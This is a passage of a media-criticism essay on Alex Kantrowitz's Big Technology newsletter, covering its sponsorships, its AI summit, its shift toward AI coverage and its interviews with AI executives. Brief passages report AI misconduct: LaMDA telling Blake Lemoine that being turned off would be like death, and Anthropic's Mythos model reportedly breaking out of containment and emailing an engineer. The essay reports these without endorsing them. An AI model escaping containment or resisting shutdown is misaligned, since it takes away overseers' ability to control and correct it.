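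The ads have also come to look more like the journalism. In July 2023, Big Technology started a series of sponsored video interviews aimed at early-stage startups, hosted by Kantrowitz. The first guests were the founders of EZ Newswire, the service that distributed the press release about the series. *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier* (Kantrowitz, 2026) included an item, clearly labeled "Sponsor", that invited readers to watch the chief executive of Hyland, a software company, "join the Big Technology Podcast" from Hyland's own conference. Kantrowitz is known for interviewing technology executives, and here a company was paying for its chief executive to appear on the same show.

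Some other posts are harder to classify. Big Technology's *Sitemap* (2025) lists Kantrowitz's interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alongside a piece on finding calm with a VIVAZEN relaxation product and a top-ten list about hair transplants. The last two titles read like promotions, but they don't show whether anybody paid for the posts or how the pages labeled them.

In July 2021, Kantrowitz argued that advertising "brings value to readers" and lets news reach more people. He also argued that email keeps a writer honest, because readers who feel manipulated stop opening the messages or unsubscribe. This discourages clickbait but does less to prevent favoritism, since readers won't unsubscribe over a story they don't know is missing. In the same post, he conceded that subscriptions create "greater alignment" because the reader becomes the customer. Big Technology has only hundreds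 of paying subscribers, so that alignment can't count for much yet.

The AI summit on June 18, 2026 added live events to the business. Big Technology first sold tickets at $100, warning that prices would rise, while it still planned to hold the summit at the SFJAZZ concert hall. The event later moved to the Commonwealth Club. Big Technology's *Join Greg Brockman, Aravind Srinivas, Aaron Levie, and More* (2026) gave an attendance cap of 200 to 250 people and called the summit "the anti-tradeshow." At the opening price, a full house would have brought in $20,000 to $25,000, from which Kantrowitz had to pay for the venue and a rooftop wine reception. Those costs help explain why he was looking for sponsors. He invited them to write in on the summit's website, and the draft schedule set aside 20 minutes for a "Sponsor / Presentation Slot."

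The show notes for the recording, from Big Technology (2026), list speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Box and the accounting firm PwC, and no sponsor. It's unclear whether anyone bought the slot. Even if nobody did, the speakers create a conflict of interest, because people bought tickets to see them. Kantrowitz would have much less of an event to sell if the president of OpenAI pulled out, whereas losing a sponsor would mean losing one fee.

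## How Big Technology came to center on AI

Kantrowitz had covered AI at BuzzFeed and in *Always Day One*, but mostly as something big companies used. At the opening of his AI summit in June 2026, he told the audience that a podcast guest had led him from the book to his current subject. The guest was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had decided that a chatbot was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own.

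### The engineer and the chatbot

Lemoine had worked at Google for seven years, most recently on its Responsible AI project. The chatbot was LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Google had unveiled in 2021. In June 2022 he told the Washington Post that LaMDA resembled a seven- or eight-year-old "that happens to know physics," and he urged Google to look after it as it would a sweet kid, according to Fortune (2023). He also published transcripts of his conversations with it. In Kantrowitz's retelling at the summit, LaMDA had told Lemoine that being turned off would be like death. Google had put Lemoine on leave on June 6 for talking to people outside the company.

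Kantrowitz read about the case and invited Lemoine onto the podcast. They happened to tape the episode on Friday, July 22, a few hours after Google fired Lemoine, who told Kantrowitz the news. Kantrowitz published the story that day, with a statement from the company, in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022). Fox Business, in *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic*, and Engadget, in *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, were among the outlets that picked it up and credited him. Engadget also got its own confirmation from Google.

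Google said in a statement, reprinted in Hot Air's *Google fires engineer who called its AI sentient* (2022), that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews. It called Lemoine's claims "wholly unfounded" and said it had spent many months trying to clarify this with him. In the rest of the statement, quoted by TechPowerUp, Google said it fired him because he had persistently broken employment and data security rules. Officially, then, Google punished him for his disclosures rather than his belief. Lemoine replied that he had only shared a conversation he had with a coworker, a defense that depends on the disputed claim that LaMDA was a coworker.

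The transcripts are weak evidence for sentience. A program trained on a huge amount of human writing will produce sentences about fearing death whether or not it feels anything. Google made a similar point when it suspended him, accusing him of "anthropomorphizing" its models, according to Fortune. The 11 reviews of LaMDA also don't settle whether it was sentient, because they examined how responsibly Google built it.

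Kantrowitz told the summit that the episode was odd but involved a very powerful technology, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later. An engineer who worked with the software had found it convincing enough to risk his job, which was a good reason to look at it more closely even if he was wrong about what it was.

### DALL-E, then ChatGPT

It's less clear that the Lemoine episode changed what Kantrowitz covered at the time. When he appeared on The Rebooting Show that autumn, he and Morrissey discussed Meta's bet on virtual reality, Apple's effect on other companies' advertising, and whether the US would ban TikTok. AI came up last, when Morrissey raised it. Morrissey set the order of topics, and by his count tech companies had just lost about $800 billion in market value, so the order doesn't prove what Kantrowitz's priorities were. Still, little in the conversation suggested that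 AI would soon dominate the newsletter.

Kantrowitz was enthusiastic about DALL-E, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions, and had been using it to illustrate Big Technology. For a story on Facebook's earnings, he had asked it for a man in a gray shirt at a casino, wearing an Oculus headset and holding cards. He said no Web3 application, built on the blockchain technology behind cryptocurrencies, had ever given anyone that kind of delight. He thought of DALL-E as a communication tool, useful because there weren't enough illustrators for everything people publish. He said nobody knew the proper way to compensate the artists whose work had influenced the pictures, and that OpenAI didn't seem to be trying.

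Morrissey asked what would happen when the robots started writing the newsletter. Kantrowitz said he was ready, because he loved finding an idea and hated the writing. He would happily feed his interviews into a program, give it some direction and rework the result. He did not expect it to replace journalists, because he said their job is to "find information that nobody knows," which takes reporting. His answer was reasonable given his own work, since he had got a global story that summer by inviting a man onto a podcast. He didn't discuss journalists who mostly rewrite what others have found, for whom the answer is less comforting.

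ChatGPT arrived about a month later and changed the plans of other technology journalists as well as Kantrowitz's. Newton (2026), in *What was Hard Fork?*, recalled that he and Kevin Roose pitched their New York Times podcast in 2021 expecting to cover attempts to rebuild the internet on the blockchain. Crypto was in decline by the time the show started in autumn 2022, and a few weeks later they had ChatGPT to cover. So Lemoine may explain why Kantrowitz paid attention to AI early, but Kantrowitz would very likely have ended up covering it anyway.

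### Counting the posts

In the newsletter's first year, Kantrowitz wrote about the tech giants' hearing before Congress and about the Federal Trade Commission's shortage of money as it sued Facebook. Between October 2 and November 19, 2026, by contrast, 11 of Big Technology's 12 posts were about AI or a company at the center of the AI boom. Three covered Anthropic's stock market debut and the finances behind it. Two came from an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, one came from an interview with an OpenAI product lead, and one was about the chipmaker Nvidia. The others dealt with AI in business, the cost of data centers, AI hackers and the danger of an AI disaster. The exception was an interview with the chief executive of the carmaker Rivian about robots, a subject close to AI.

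Google had a post mainly about it, but the other four companies in his book, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, did not. Seven weeks is a short period, and any technology newsletter would have covered an Anthropic stock offering heavily that autumn, but the shift to AI had already been under way for some time.

TheWrap ran 15 of his columns between November 2024 and October 2025. AI appeared in the headline or summary of all but one, which was about the payments Apple receives from Google. Four of the 15 were mainly about Apple, including three on how AI would affect the company. TheWrap may not have run everything he wrote, so the newsletter is a useful check. An automated feed of Big Technology posts from 2025 has 23 articles, not counting a reader survey and a discount offer. Four had no obvious connection to AI: two on Amazon's advertising business, one on Amazon and the trade war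 with China, and an interview with Condoleezza Rice about funding for universities. Advertising was an old subject for Kantrowitz, a former ad buyer, and he billed one of those stories as "the definitive, inside story."

In 2025, Kantrowitz was still writing about the tech giants as businesses in their own right. By autumn 2026, he rarely did so except in connection with AI.

Kantrowitz hasn't updated the About page, which still lists five giants, to reflect the focus on AI. He also still calls Big Technology "a one-person publication" in the letter signed Alex, though Marty Swant shared the byline on two of the 12 autumn posts. The outdated list of companies matters a bit more than the outdated staffing, because readers who sign up for coverage of Amazon and Apple will get a lot of Anthropic coverage.

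### Interviews with the people building it

Kantrowitz covers AI mainly through long interviews with people who run AI companies. The most ambitious was with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in July 2025. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Kantrowitz opened the podcast by listing what Amodei had done in recent months, such as predicting that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and cutting off the coding company Windsurf's access to Anthropic's best models. In the written profile, Kantrowitz asked what had gotten into Amodei.

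Part of the answer was Amodei's father, who died in 2006 of a rare illness. Within four years, a breakthrough had taken that illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei said he got "really angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, because he knew how much harm a few years' delay could do. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard." Lichtenberg (2025), in the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, wrote that Amodei had rarely laid out his position so fully.

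The story about Amodei's father is good evidence that Amodei wants the benefits of AI. It has less to do with Huang's charge, since a person can sincerely want cures and also want to control who develops them. For Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Kantrowitz did more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors. To his credit, he also reported that some people at OpenAI, where Amodei used to work, had seen Amodei's focus on safety as a way to control the company. He printed replies from OpenAI and from Nvidia, which accused Amodei of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors.

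The profile also explains why Amodei expects so much so soon. At the Chinese search company Baidu, he and his colleagues found that speech recognition improved smoothly as they used more computing power, more data and larger models. Researchers call this pattern the scaling laws, though Kantrowitz pointed out that it is really an observation. If the pattern continues, a company can get much better AI by spending much more money, which is roughly what the industry has since done. This is the "physiology" that Kantrowitz has promised readers since 2020. The profile's weakness, which a reviewer had also found in his book, is that it puts a lot of weight on the character of the man at the top.

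Kantrowitz interviewed Sam Altman in December 2025 in a studio at OpenAI's headquarters. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, Kantrowitz (2025) reported that OpenAI had declared a "Code Red," an internal emergency, after Google released its Gemini 3 model. He began by saying that, for the first time he could remember, OpenAI didn't seem to have a clear lead, and asked how and when it would come out of this. By his summary, Altman's plan was to get people using OpenAI's products, keep them there with the best models, and have enough computing power to serve them.

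Altman also said he was "0%" excited about running a public company and that being public might be "really annoying," and this was the remark that spread. Fortune reported it the next day in *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025). Fortune used the quote again in June 2026, when OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock offering. The quote was more newsworthy by then because Altman was about to run a public company.

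At the summit in June 2026, Kantrowitz interviewed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on stage. According to the machine-made transcript, *Big Technology AI Summit (full)*, he asked whether Brockman ever worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay back all the money it was spending, given how new the business was. Brockman argued that computing power would stay scarce, demand would outrun supply and the scaling laws showed no sign of reaching a limit. OpenAI's strategy was to buy all the computing power it could. A few minutes later, Kantrowitz asked how the finances could work if prices fell. This was the right follow-up because strong demand doesn't guarantee a profit if competitors force a company to sell cheaply.

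The Pichai interview, published in two parts in October 2026, also covered the shortage of computing power. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google was giving up revenue from its cloud business, which rents computers to other companies, to keep capacity for its own AI research. Kantrowitz also reported that Pichai thought the end state of recursive self-improvement was far away. In that process, AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI.

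### Kantrowitz's own views on the risks

Kantrowitz talks to so many people with strong opinions that their views are easy to mistake for his. Two views that aren't his are Senator Mark Warner's and Aaron Levie's. In Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*, Warner is "terrified" about whether Congress can keep up. Levie, the head of the software company Box, argued at the summit that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the models alone.

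Kantrowitz once dismissed the worst fears about AI. In an undated Freethink article, *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong*, he called for pushback against "unhinged rumor mongering." He said AI couldn't really generalize beyond its training data and wouldn't come up with new schools of thought. It might read your PDF and point out the interesting parts, he said, but nobody was giving it the nuclear codes. He didn't think a hacker with AI could damage military systems "today." The article's examples suggest it dates from the early chatbot years.

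Much of that reassurance depended on AI being weak and having little access to anything. But in June 2026, Kantrowitz told the summit that models had learned to code and take actions, and that evaluators had them working alone on 16-hour tasks. He said the government was panicking. Days earlier, it had forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models off the market, as Big Technology noted in its introduction to the recording. He said live journalism should ask what the technology will do next, and what happens if it works or goes wrong.

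Kantrowitz remained fairly optimistic about jobs. In a spring 2026 essay on whether AI will create a permanent underclass of people with nothing to offer employers, he answered "Maybe, But Likely Not" and called such predictions "impossibly pessimistic about human nature."

On October 30, 2026, he published an essay headlined "Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe To Happen?" He wrote that the disaster will come first and the action to prevent it afterward, and that "the entire thing is backwards." This is very different from his earlier statement that it's "just not going to happen," but he was then talking about nuclear weapons and military systems at a particular moment. "Catastrophe" is a broader word that would include a severe cyberattack. The day before the essay came out, he had published an interview with Snehal Antani, the head of the security company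 Horizon3, about hype in AI hacking and the real danger of faster attacks.

The October essay is also in some tension with the spring one. Kantrowitz had found the economic pessimists too gloomy about human nature, but in October he expected people to do nothing until after the harm. He can hold both views, because people are often good at adapting to a change and bad at preparing for it. But if the first disaster is a large one, preparation is what matters, so the October essay makes the more serious claim.

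### What access does to the coverage

Selling tickets to see AI executives creates a conflict of interest, and so does interviewing them, because Kantrowitz needs them to come back. Big Technology advertised the summit by calling its show "the podcast AI leaders listen to" and listing past guests, including Altman, Brockman and Amodei. Five of the 12 autumn 2026 posts came from interviews with executives about their own companies or industries, so Big Technology depends considerably on access to executives, though far from entirely.

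Kantrowitz says he refuses embargoes, but a company can still influence timing by arranging an interview. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spoke to him in the middle of a public feud, and Kantrowitz described him as "anxious to get started." Kantrowitz introduced the podcast by saying that Amodei was there to "fire back" at his critics. The interview was very good, and it let Anthropic get its message out.

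He has also been tough on companies that give him access. At the summit, with the head of Anthropic Labs on the program, he suggested that Anthropic was partly to blame for its troubles. It had named a model Mythos and published an account of the model breaking out of its containment and emailing an engineer who was eating a sandwich in the park. He asked Levie whether the government's reaction was really surprising. In October, in an article about Anthropic's stock offering, he called the markets' faith in the AI story "tenuous." He also published a piece asking whether Huang could survive a scandal over his personal conduct. That piece is weaker evidence of independence, because Huang isn't among the guests in the summit's advertisement, and Kantrowitz risks less by criticizing someone who doesn't come on the show.

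If access softens the coverage, it seems to affect the choice of subject more than the tone. The published list of questions for Brockman, OpenAI's president, has 12 entries, nearly all about products, competitors and money. None is about what happens if the technology goes wrong, which was one of the questions Kantrowitz had opened the day with. The list may be incomplete, and Brockman did stress user control and oversight in a segment on trust. But he was on stage days after the government had pulled a rival's models, which made it a good time to ask him directly about the risks.

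The same thing may have happened with spending. Kantrowitz wrote afterward that the biggest lesson of the summit was a consensus that AI spending would keep rising. Several speakers sell AI, and the reporters he invited were more cautious. Anissa Gardizy of The Information expected about half of the data centers under construction to miss their deadlines, and Max Cherney of Reuters thought the chip industry would probably have too much capacity eventually. Spending can keep rising for a while even if they are right, but their doubts are a reason to question whether there was a consensus.
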